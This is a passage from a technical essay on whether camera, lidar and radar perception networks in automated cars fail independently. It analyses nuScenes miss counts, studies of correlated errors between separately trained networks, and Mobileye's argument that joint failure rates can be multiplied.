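Published results for two weaker camera networks show how much a better camera network helps. The lidar detector stayed the same, so it missed the same 50.8% of pedestrians each time. Pedestrians that only the camera found made up 6.4% of all pedestrians with the weakest camera network, 9.5% with the next and 13.7% with the best, so joint misses, where both detectors missed the pedestrian, fell from 44.4% to 41.3% and then to 37.1%. Across the same three networks, the camera's mean average precision nearly doubled, from 29.8% to 55.0%. For cars, joint misses fell only from 25.7% to 23.0%.

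### How far the counts apply to a real car

Some features of the data make the dependence look stronger than it would be in driving. Cao and colleagues put the range limit of the two detectors at about 50 m, and about a fifth of the objects are farther away than that. Excluding those objects lowers joint misses to about 24% and the correlation to about 0.34, while the ratio stays at 1.5. Many of the remaining objects are behind other vehicles, and a car may not need to react to them yet. Both networks were also trained on the same nuScenes drives, so they may share gaps that networks trained on separate data would not.

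The matching rule probably has the opposite effect, weakening the measured correlation. If a detector places a pedestrian's 0.6 m wide box 0.35 m too far away, the overlap falls below the threshold and the pedestrian counts as missed, although a real car would still brake. A 4.5 m long car can be misplaced by more than 2 m along its length and still count as found. Camera networks misjudge distance more often than lidar networks, so most of these misses occur only in the camera network.

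The annotations also leave out some joint misses. Annotators worked from recordings made by the same car's sensors, so they did not draw a box around any object that none of the sensors picked up. Such an object would be the clearest example of common-cause failure, but it is missing from both the count of joint misses and the total number of objects.

A different confidence threshold would change the miss rates. Cao and colleagues repeated their analysis with confidence thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 and overlap thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, and most of their rules about which sensor to trust still held. They did not publish the four-way counts for these settings. A safety engineer would probably accept more ghost detections to get fewer misses. Judging by the pattern across distances, fewer misses would raise the dependence ratio and could lower the correlation.

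The estimates are also less precise than the large number of objects suggests, because each frame contains about 31 objects and successive frames show many of the same parked cars. This does not bias the estimates.

The data don't label the weather or lighting for individual objects. Darkness mainly weakens the camera, which would lower the correlation between the two detectors' misses, while fog weakens both sensors and would raise it. If nuScenes contains less fog than the roads where a car will drive, the counts understate how often both detectors would miss the same object there.

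Finally, the counts cover only misses. False detections may be less likely to coincide, according to indirect evidence from *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024). *VaLID* used camera networks to check the cars that lidar networks reported in KITTI, another public driving dataset, and removed 63.9% of the lidar networks' false detections on average. In one of the harder tests, false detections fell from 3,620 to 887, while correct detections fell only from 5,364 to 5,266. But a detection counted as false whenever it overlapped the true box by less than 70%, so some false detections were real cars reported in slightly wrong places. The checking program also used the lidar network's own confidence, so the reduction was not due to the camera alone.

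### Radar and bad weather

Recent tests with radar in bad weather report accuracy scores for whole systems instead of counting joint misses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* measured shared errors between neural networks, but its 2021 findings do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared a camera system with two radar systems. The camera's F1 score dropped to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and more than 90% of the objects it reported were false. Both radar systems stayed above 0.44 in all conditions. The training data contained no fog or light snow, which may partly explain the camera's low scores, but the radar systems had the same disadvantage.

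If the camera detects almost nothing in fog, the car loses its redundancy even though the product rule still holds. The camera and radar together miss almost exactly what the radar misses alone. Because the camera's miss rate is near 100%, the product of the two miss rates is also close to the radar's miss rate, so the dependence ratio is close to 1.

In the bad-weather tests of *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to a system with camera and radar raised its average precision from 41.5 to 66.4 out of 100. The lidar must have found or correctly located many objects that the other two sensors did not. Adding a camera to a system with lidar and radar sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse, because weather had corrupted the images. The scores do not show how many objects all three sensors missed.

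Some of the causes of the nuScenes misses probably affect radar too. In examples from *DeepFusion* (2022), a radar network had trouble detecting distant cars and partly hidden stationary cars, but found them when it also had camera images. A lidar network missed heavily hidden cars that it found when camera images were added. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate miss rates, but they suggest that distance and obstruction make detection harder for all three sensors.

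A lidar can also miss a single object while detecting others around it normally. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a recording from a commercial system on a rainy day in which a black car returned almost no laser points and a white car beside it returned the usual number. A camera could still detect the black car in daylight, but this helps only if the vehicle's fusion software keeps that detection. The fusion networks in the study relied so heavily on lidar that they tended to fail when the lidar did. A vehicle using such a network may therefore miss an object that only its camera could detect.

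### Estimating miss rates without labels

People can label only a small part of what a fleet records. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to estimate sensor reliability from unlabelled drives by comparing redundant sensors with each other.

The method uses reports about one area of road, which at any moment either contains an object or does not. Each sensor reports yes or no, so three sensors can produce eight patterns. Fitting a statistical model to how often each pattern occurs gives estimates of how often an object is present, how often each sensor detects it, and how often each sensor reports an object that isn't there.

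Detection patterns from three sensors alone are not enough to measure dependence between the sensors. Each sensor either reports an object or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. Even a model that assumes the sensors are independent, given whether an object is present, has seven unknowns: the frequency of objects, three detection rates and three false-detection rates. To estimate dependence as well, an engineer needs more sensors or has to assume something about the dependence in advance.

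Common-cause misses are especially hard to find in the record because all three sensors report nothing when they all miss a pedestrian, just as they would on an empty road.

The resulting error is large in the nuScenes counts. Suppose nobody had labelled the objects, and an engineer assumed that the two detectors were independent and produced no ghosts. The camera found 37.8 of every 60.2 objects that the lidar found, so the engineer would estimate the camera's detection rate at 63%, when it was really 46%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. For every 100 real objects, the engineer would calculate that both detectors had missed 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or about five. They had actually missed 31, so a dependence ratio of only 1.5 made the estimate six times too low.

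In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) recovered the correct reliabilities from synthetic data when their model of the dependence between sensors was adequate. They said the main challenge was checking that model without labels.

Tests on real data have had mixed results. In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) estimated the reliabilities of five sensors with overlapping views, then compared the estimates with labels from people and a high-resolution lidar. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the labelled values closely. They may be good enough to identify a bad sensor, but a safety case that relies on a small joint miss rate needs more accurate estimates.

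Kryda, Qiu and colleagues applied the approach to camera and lidar recordings from the Waymo dataset in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023). The estimates were close under some settings but not under others. One likely reason is that the method first converts each sensor's list of objects into occupied and empty areas. The size of an area and the rule for calling it occupied can determine whether two slightly different positions count as agreement. Without labels, an engineer can't reliably tell which setting is right.

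Berk and colleagues (2018) expected only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar because the sensors measure differently, but listed it as a topic for future research. The nuScenes correlation of 0.40 indicates more than weak dependence.

### Collisions with chains and gates

Waymo's fifth-generation robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, so their collisions could show which objects several sensors miss together. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had asked about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

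Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". This could mean that the sensors missed a chain, or that the software detected it but treated it as something the car could drive through. The report names no sensor, and the field for the cause reads "not reported". NHTSA (2025) lists the affected component as self-driving software and says only that the software may cause such collisions.

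Waymo changed only the software, in an update that reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, and reports that this made such collisions significantly less likely. The existing sensors must therefore have been recording enough information to avoid at least some of them. This points to a weakness in the software that interprets the signals or decides how to respond. Such a weakness can cause a collision even when several sensors are working. Some chains may also have been too thin for the sensors to detect reliably.

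A later recall shows why a collision or traffic violation by a multi-sensor car is poor evidence that its sensors all missed the same object. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it describes the fix as a change in behaviour. School buses are large, so a failure to detect them is unlikely to explain the citations.

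Neither recall gives a joint miss rate. Calculating one for the chains and gates would require the number of barriers the fleet detected and avoided, as well as the output of each sensor's channel before all 16 collisions, if the cars had separate channels.

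## Whether separately trained networks make the same errors

If a miss comes from a weakness in software, a second sensor helps only if its network does not have the same weakness. Developers try to ensure this by training the networks separately. Training starts from random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. "Independently trained" sometimes means only that two networks started from different random numbers. Roughly from the least separation to the most, two networks can have:

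- different random starting weights
- different architectures, meaning the type and arrangement of their layers
- different training examples
- labels from different people, rules or software
- data from different sensors

Networks can be separate in one respect but not in others. If two companies design their own networks but train them on the same public dataset, the networks share examples and labels. A camera network and a lidar network can also share labels.

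### Letters, photographs and digits

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters or to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared their training data, their architecture and the method of drawing their starting weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

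On letters, the failure correlation was 0.71 in all four combinations with shared data, and 0.57 or 0.58 in the four with separate data. On photographs, it was 0.73 or 0.74 with shared data and 0.65 or 0.66 with separate data. Changing the architecture or the starting method made almost no difference. But the second architecture only added a third layer of image filters to the first one's two, so the result is weak evidence about radically different designs.

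The table compares the two extremes. Its last two columns follow from the others by the formula for equally reliable channels.

| Test images | Shared by the two networks | Failure correlation | Each network wrong | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Data, architecture, starting method | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 74% |
| Letters | None of these | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 62% |
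| Photographs | Data, architecture, starting method | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 80% |
| Photographs | None of these | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 77% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors but did not make joint failures rarer, because the networks became less accurate. The study reports that every network had the same amount of training data, which leaves the loss of accuracy unexplained, though it looks like the effect of training on half as many examples.

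Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation for pairs that shared nothing fell to about 0.25, which is still too high for their errors to be independent. In the most confident groups, it was close to 1. Those groups probably contain few errors, so the figure is imprecise, but it suggests that confident errors are nearly always shared. If so, agreement between two confident networks is weak evidence that they are right.

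These networks failed often, whereas the safety argument concerns rare failures. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested much more accurate networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. One network misread 42 digits, and a version using a different numerical precision misread 49. The published agreement rates imply that both misread the same 24, compared with an expected 0.2 if their errors were independent. The dependence ratio is therefore about 120, compared with about 8 for the letter networks with shared data. The correlation is lower, however, at about 0.53. On 21 of the 24 digits, both networks gave the same wrong answer.

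Doran and Reif also tested a network with a quite different architecture. It misread 1.6% of all digits, but 25 of the 42 (60%) that the first network had misread.

### Penalizing shared errors

Developers can also train networks together and discourage them from making the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that applied when one network was wrong and the other assigned a high probability to the same wrong answer. A very heavy penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the two networks fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

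Groups of five networks gave a similar result. Without the penalty, each network was right on about 91% of the letters, yet all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only a few letters per million. A majority vote was right on 92% of the letters, hardly better than one network. A heavy penalty lowered the mean correlation from about 0.7 to 0.43, but the accuracy of the individual networks then ranged from 39% to 91%.

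Another penalty, which targeted the error correlation directly, pushed it below zero but helped the group even less. Training can easily lower the correlation by making one network fail on images that the other handles well, so a low correlation makes a car safer only if the networks fail together less often.

To imitate different sensors, the researchers rotated three-dimensional digits to five angles, made a flat image of each view, and gave each network the images from one angle. The mean correlation was 0.24 without any penalty, and adding a penalty did not improve the group. Each network was right on 70% to 82% of the digits. All five were wrong on about 3%, roughly 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

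Different views therefore reduced dependence much more than different training data did. It is unclear whether real sensors would reduce it more or less. A camera and a lidar could be less dependent because they measure different things, while these views differed only in angle. But a van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor, and nothing hid a digit from all five networks. The camera and lidar detectors in the nuScenes counts had a higher correlation, at 0.40.

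These networks are all small and old, and they classify single characters or thumbnails rather than find objects in a street scene. The correlations between their errors are evidence that separate training does not guarantee independence, but they are not estimates of how correlated errors would be between perception networks in a car.

### Error consistency in larger networks

Studies of larger networks often measure how consistently two networks are right and wrong on the same images. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate networks agree on most images even if their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers, each right 95% of the time, who are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images.

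Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they call error consistency, which is the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For networks with accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Independent networks have a κ of 0, and networks that are always right or wrong on the same inputs have a κ of 1. If two networks are equally accurate, κ equals the failure correlation ρ.

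Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Error consistency was generally very high, even between different architectures. The highest value, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of another family, on 160 images that resembled line drawings. The researchers warned that combining such networks may help less than developers would like.

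*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet networks. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 62%. Those averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that the less accurate network in a pair was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images in every pair, and on fewer than 5% in about three-quarters of pairs. Such a network can therefore correct few of a more accurate one's errors.

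When the two accuracies differ, κ understates dependence even more than the failure correlation does. In the earlier example, one channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 100, and the second always fails when the first does. Their failure correlation is about 0.1, but κ is only 0.02. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that κ between networks and people was low at least partly because their accuracies were unequal. Networks trained on ImageNet also looked less alike by the paper's own measure than by κ.

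### Very different training methods

The ImageNet networks in these comparisons had mostly been trained in similar ways on the same photographs. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 networks, some of them trained very differently, with ResNet-50, a standard network that classified 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. For each comparison, they published the share of images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly. The failure correlations and conditional failure probabilities below are calculated from those shares. All the networks in the table have accuracies between 74% and 78%.

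| Second network | Main difference from ResNet-50 | Failure correlation | Wrong when ResNet-50 is wrong | Accuracy of the pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 again | Random start | 0.77 | 82% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 0.68 | 75% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 0.60 | 73% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training method | 0.65 | 74% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, larger version of ImageNet | 0.65 | 70% | 79.7% |
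| CLIP-S | Training method, separately collected images | 0.54 | 66% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L | The same, without ImageNet labels | 0.41 | 54% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN | The same, without ImageNet labels | 0.37 | 53% | 83.4% |

Architecture mattered more here than in the letter experiment, probably because these designs differ by much more than one layer. Error correlation fell most with CLIP and ALIGN, which learned by matching images to text instead of sorting them into fixed classes. CLIP-S used ImageNet labels to train its final layer, while the listed versions of CLIP-L and ALIGN used none. Their lower correlations suggest that separate labels help, although the networks also differ in other ways.

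Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP-S did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. When networks have complementary strengths like these, even weak ones can improve the accuracy of a stronger one. The researchers started with a network that was 82.9% accurate and reached 86.7% by adding only networks that were at most 77.4% accurate.

This is the best evidence that developers can deliberately make networks fail differently. ALIGN was still wrong on 53% of the images that ResNet-50 misclassified, compared with about 25% of all images. Part of that overlap may come from ambiguous photographs or wrong labels in the test set.

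More capable language models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The test format can exaggerate how many errors models share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced the largest pattern of shared errors beyond overall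 skill to a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one model. Whether better object detectors also share more of their errors is an open question.

### Object detectors in driving scenes

Few counts of errors shared between object detectors have been published, and the most direct ones come from a simulator. Nagao and Machida ran detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated drive. They counted missed objects and false detections together, so their figures are not miss rates.

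Five detectors of different designs, all using the same central camera, were all wrong about 4.4% of the pooled objects. One detector, run on images from five cameras mounted up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, was wrong about 9.7% of them in all five views. Changing the network therefore reduced shared errors more than moving the camera did, although the side cameras were at a disadvantage because the scoring used the objects visible from the centre.

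Networks with related designs shared more errors. Three versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, were all wrong on the same 13.1% of objects. For the most complementary group of three, whose designs were unrelated, the figure was 5.4%. A carmaker that replaces one YOLO version with another gets much less diversity than a different design would provide.

### Why different networks fail on the same images

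Some images are hard for any network because the object is tiny, mostly hidden or badly lit. The difficulty function applies here too, and training the networks separately cannot recover information the camera did not record.

Image difficulty cannot explain many shared errors, because people do not make them. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The κ between two people was 0.33 on average. ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.07 with people but 0.71 with a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The networks had probably learned similar shortcuts from the same photographs.

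Gaps in the training data, such as the missing wheelchair users in the earlier example, have the same effect. Using different sensors does not solve this if each network can report only the classes on a fixed list. The camera may clearly record a mattress on the road, and the lidar may return hundreds of points from it, yet neither network reports an obstacle. A channel that reports any solid object in the car's path, whatever its class, would avoid this failure.

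Labelling rules can cause separately trained networks to miss the same objects, even when those objects appear in the training data. Suppose annotators follow a rule to skip anyone who is less than one-fifth visible. Every network trained on those labels learns to treat a child's head above a parked car as background. If the test labels follow the same rule, the miss will not count as an error.

Many developers start from a pretrained backbone, a network that has already learned general image features from a large dataset, and adapt it to their own task. Two detectors with the same backbone may inherit the same blind spots. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, adapted several backbones to four image datasets and found that those with high error rates on one dataset tended to have high error rates on others. This shows that the quality of a backbone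 carries over to the networks built on it. But because the study compared error rates across datasets and not errors on individual images, it does not show that two such networks fail on the same pedestrian.

Networks that use the same camera also share its faults. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated damaged and dirty cameras. Most detectors tolerated scratches and dirt well, but condensation and ice severely affected all of them. None of the detectors had been trained on images with altered colours, so they all lacked preparation for a faulty colour filter.

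Separately trained networks can misclassify the same inputs. An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice, and networks with different weights or architectures often misclassify the altered image too. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, report that three networks voting together resisted two standard attacks better than single networks did. Voting works well if an attack affects only one of the three, but not if it causes two to make the same error. Ordinary objects can also cause shared errors. Every camera network may classify a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus as a pedestrian, while a lidar measures a flat panel.

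### When one sensor labels the other's data

Labelling by hand is slow, so a developer may use one sensor's data to label another's. A lidar network finds the cars and pedestrians in a recording, and software copies its boxes onto the camera images taken at the same moment. The camera network then learns from these labels. It benefits from lidar's accurate distance measurements, which a camera cannot make directly, but it can also learn to repeat the lidar's misses.

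Suppose the lidar network misses most black cars because they reflect little laser light. The camera images show these cars clearly, but the labels mark them as background, so the camera network can learn to use their colour and shape to dismiss them. Both channels then miss the same car on the road. The camera's signal was good enough to detect it, and the common cause is the labels.

A camera network trained on labels from a lidar network does not learn all of the lidar network's errors. If the lidar network misses cars at random, the camera network also trains on thousands of similar cars with correct labels, and the mistakes largely average out. The camera network is most likely to learn the misses when they occur in conditions that can be recognized in camera images.

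The same condition applies when a camera network labels lidar data. If the camera network misses many pedestrians at night, the lidar network cannot easily learn to miss people only in the dark, because a pedestrian produces much the same lidar points by day and by night. The wrong labels may still make it less confident about all pedestrians. But if the camera network misses distant pedestrians, the lidar network can learn to ignore them, because its data include distance.

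Testing against the same lidar-based labels hides the problem. If the lidar misses a black car and the camera detects it, the test counts the camera's correct detection as a false positive. If both miss the car, the test records no error, just as the nuScenes counts left out objects that no sensor detected.

Developers can weaken the link by having people label a sample of each sensor's data separately, or by accepting an object into the labels if either sensor detects it. The second method recovers the black car, but it adds more ghosts to the training data and still omits objects that both sensors miss. A developer who claims that two channels are diverse therefore needs to know where each network's labels came from, as well as which sensor it uses.

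### Why ensembles still improve accuracy

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks and often outperforms its individual members. This is consistent with the evidence of shared errors, because combining outputs can remove the errors that differ between networks even if shared errors remain.

Suppose each network fails on 10% of images. Every network fails on the same 4% of images, and the other 6% vary from one network to the next. A vote among many networks could remove nearly all of the varying errors and cut the failure rate to about 4%, but adding more networks would never bring it below that.

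ResNet-50 and ALIGN were each wrong on about 24% of ImageNet images, and both were wrong on about 12.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 5.8%. Combining the two networks lowered the error rate to 16.6%, and images that both got wrong account for roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors.

With Nagao and Machida's detectors, the benefit of each added network shrank:

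| Number of detectors | Errors shared by all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% |

If five detectors were each wrong about one object in five, and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about only 0.03% of the objects.

A real vote also has to choose between conflicting outputs. The best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. Four detectors together reached 0.609 when at least half had to report an object. Adding the weakest detector as a fifth lowered the score to 0.559, even though it reduced the number of shared errors. When one detector processed images from the five cameras, every voting rule did worse than the central camera alone.

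N-version machine learning applies N-version programming to trained networks, and designers can weight the networks' votes to suit the hazard. Gao and colleagues used three networks and gave more weight to those whose typical mistakes were less dangerous. They treated reading a speed limit of 20 as 70, for example, as worse than confusing two warning signs. They report better accuracy and fewer severe errors than with single networks, but a count of severe errors does not show how often all three networks failed together.

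If a system can stop safely when two networks disagree, comparing their outputs can help even without a vote. For the two digit-recognition networks that Doran and Reif tested, this would have reduced undetected errors from 42 to 21 in 10,000, but the system would have given no answer on 46 images. Halving the undetected errors may well justify a second network. Multiplying the two error rates would have predicted at most 0.2 undetected errors, about a hundredth of the actual number.

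## The argument for testing each channel on its own

Developers also have a practical reason to multiply failure rates. Proving that a car almost never fails takes an enormous amount of driving. If two channels fail independently, a developer can test each one separately against a much easier target, which takes far less driving, and then multiply their failure rates to calculate how often both will fail.

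Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems, has argued this way since 2017:

1. Nobody can drive far enough to prove a very low failure rate directly.
2. If two channels can each detect every hazard alone, the car is in danger only when both fail at once.
3. The channels fail independently, so their joint failure rate is the product of their separate rates.
4. Each channel therefore only has to reach the square root of the target, which a test can show.

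### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume that society will accept automated cars only if their rate is a thousand times lower, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Driving that far without a fatal accident would not be enough to demonstrate the rate, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a fatal accident.

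Their alternative is to build three subsystems that use different technologies and take a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. They do not require complete independence. For each pair of subsystems, they assume that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c is a constant. In other words, c is a ceiling on the dependence ratio. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a dangerous miss, the majority misses with a probability of at most 3cp², because any of three pairs could miss together. The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total is 6cp². With c = 1, a total of one in a billion hours allows each subsystem one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. That is why they say that about 100,000 examples are enough instead of a billion.

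The weak point is c, for which they give no value. A fixed c implies that the failure correlation shrinks as the subsystems improve. If the correlation instead stays at 0.01, c grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Each subsystem would then have to fail no more than once in about 60 million hours, and most of the saving would disappear.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, applied the argument to two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, set a target of one dangerous sensing failure in ten million hours. He calculated that if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test a channel to the 10,000-hour standard in a few months. Some of his comparisons are wrong, but the mistakes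 do not affect the logic of the argument. Ten million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 100 million hours is 2,000 times his figure for human drivers, not 10,000.

Separate testing also requires each channel to handle every driving task without the other. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, an undated product page, describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. This goes further than many cars, which use their sensors only to complement each other. But neither radar nor lidar measures colour, so only the cameras can detect that a traffic light is red, and the product rule cannot apply to that task. If both channels use the same stored map, an error in the map could also cause errors in both.

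### Mobileye's current claim

Mobileye still makes the independence claim in an undated statement of its safety methodology. It writes that dividing the system by sensor type makes the probability of missing a critical object "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". On its product page, Mobileye promises that tens of thousands of hours of test data will be enough, instead of hundreds of millions. Using different sensors probably makes failures less dependent, but the product rule requires them to be fully independent. Neither page gives a measured rate of joint failure.

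In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. The analogy works for software bugs, but water can disable both phones at once, just as fog can impair both a camera and a lidar.

Mobileye has changed how it combines the outputs. A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but three systems may give three different answers about where the lane is. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, describe a replacement with three parts:

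- The Primary system proposes an answer.
- The Guardian checks whether that answer is valid.
- The Fallback system supplies another answer, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the first.

The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail. For example, the Guardian may approve a wrong answer from the Primary, or it may reject a right one when the Fallback is wrong. If each part fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the result is wrong with probability about 3ε², as in a majority vote.

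Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explicitly assume that sensor systems fail independently. In their example, each system fails about once in 1,000 hours, which gives about three wrong results per million hours. If the correlation between each pair were 0.01, there would be about 33. They also use a small mathematical model to argue that training a separate network for each sensor works better than training one network on all the data. That model also assumes independent errors, so it is not evidence that real sensors have them.

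The company's safety target has changed too. The 2017 target was a thousand times stricter than human performance. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the average time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers and the system to eliminate unreasonable risks. On its product page, the company still calls for cars that are several orders of magnitude safer than human drivers.

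Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), a report on a presentation by Shashua, further distinguishes between reproducible and rare failures. Developers should find and remove failures that they can easily reproduce on a test track, such as not reacting to a baby lying on the road, and use redundancy for rare failures that are hard to predict or reproduce. This improves on the 2017 argument. Reproducible failures come from inputs that are consistently hard, and such inputs cause most joint failures in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Removing these failures should lower the dependence between channels, although it does not show how much dependence is left.

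### Whether fog makes lidar miss objects too

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defended their assumption by comparing how the sensors fail. Bad weather affects cameras, but radar works well in it. Irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to affect cameras. They concluded that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors.

Measurements of radar and cameras in fog broadly support this reasoning, but it does not cover demands that are hard for both sensors in any weather, such as a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van.

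Cameras and lidar are a harder case because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the two to make opposite errors. The camera may miss an object, while particles in the air may reflect the lidar's light and make it report a ghost, an object that isn't there. The researchers calculate misses and ghosts separately, so a camera miss and a lidar ghost would not count as a joint failure of either kind.

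This defence fails if the lidar also misses objects in fog, and chamber tests by Weihmayr and colleagues showed that it can miss a pedestrian dummy. A single laser pulse can produce both a ghost and a miss. Weihmayr and colleagues did not count joint misses, so the size of the dependence in fog is unknown.

### Whether a ghost causes harm

The effect of a ghost depends on what the channels vote on. Suppose a pedestrian stands 25 m ahead in fog. The camera reports nothing, the lidar misses the pedestrian but reports a ghost 5 m away, and the radar detects the pedestrian.

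| Voting rule | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Brake if two of three channels consider the situation dangerous | It brakes, because the lidar's ghost supports the radar |
| Brake if two of three channels report the same object | It drives on, because each object has only one vote |
| Brake if any channel reports an object | It brakes, but it also brakes for ghosts when the road is empty |

The 2017 design uses the rule in the top row, so a ghost can accidentally make up for a miss. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a related rule. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it calculates safety limits from each sensor channel separately and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. It also has a channel that combines data from all sensors. Under either rule, if the camera and lidar both report a clear road, the radar's warning is not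 enough by itself to trigger the response.

With only two channels, the product rule cannot apply to both misses and ghosts. The miss rates of the two channels in Weast's car multiply only if the car brakes when either channel reports a hazard, and in that case their ghost rates add.

Weast considers unnecessary braking a matter of comfort because it does not cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance, though he acknowledges that some follow too closely. The 2017 paper treats ghosts as a safety problem because hard braking at high speed can be dangerous when another car is close behind. If three channels produce ghosts equally often, braking whenever any one of them detects an obstacle would roughly triple the unnecessary braking.

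Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that ghosts in fog are unlikely to be dangerous, because the lidar will already have made the car slow down. Slowing down is sensible and leaves more time to detect real objects. But their rule requires two votes to declare a situation dangerous, and they do not explain how the lidar alone could slow the car. If it can, its ghosts can also slow the car on a clear road. The reply also applies better to a fog bank than to spray from an overtaking car, which can block a camera within seconds at full speed.

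### What a small correlation costs in test data

Even if camera and lidar failures are only weakly dependent, testing becomes much more expensive. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames a developer would need to prove that a car's perception is safe enough. Their best case starts from German traffic in 2019:

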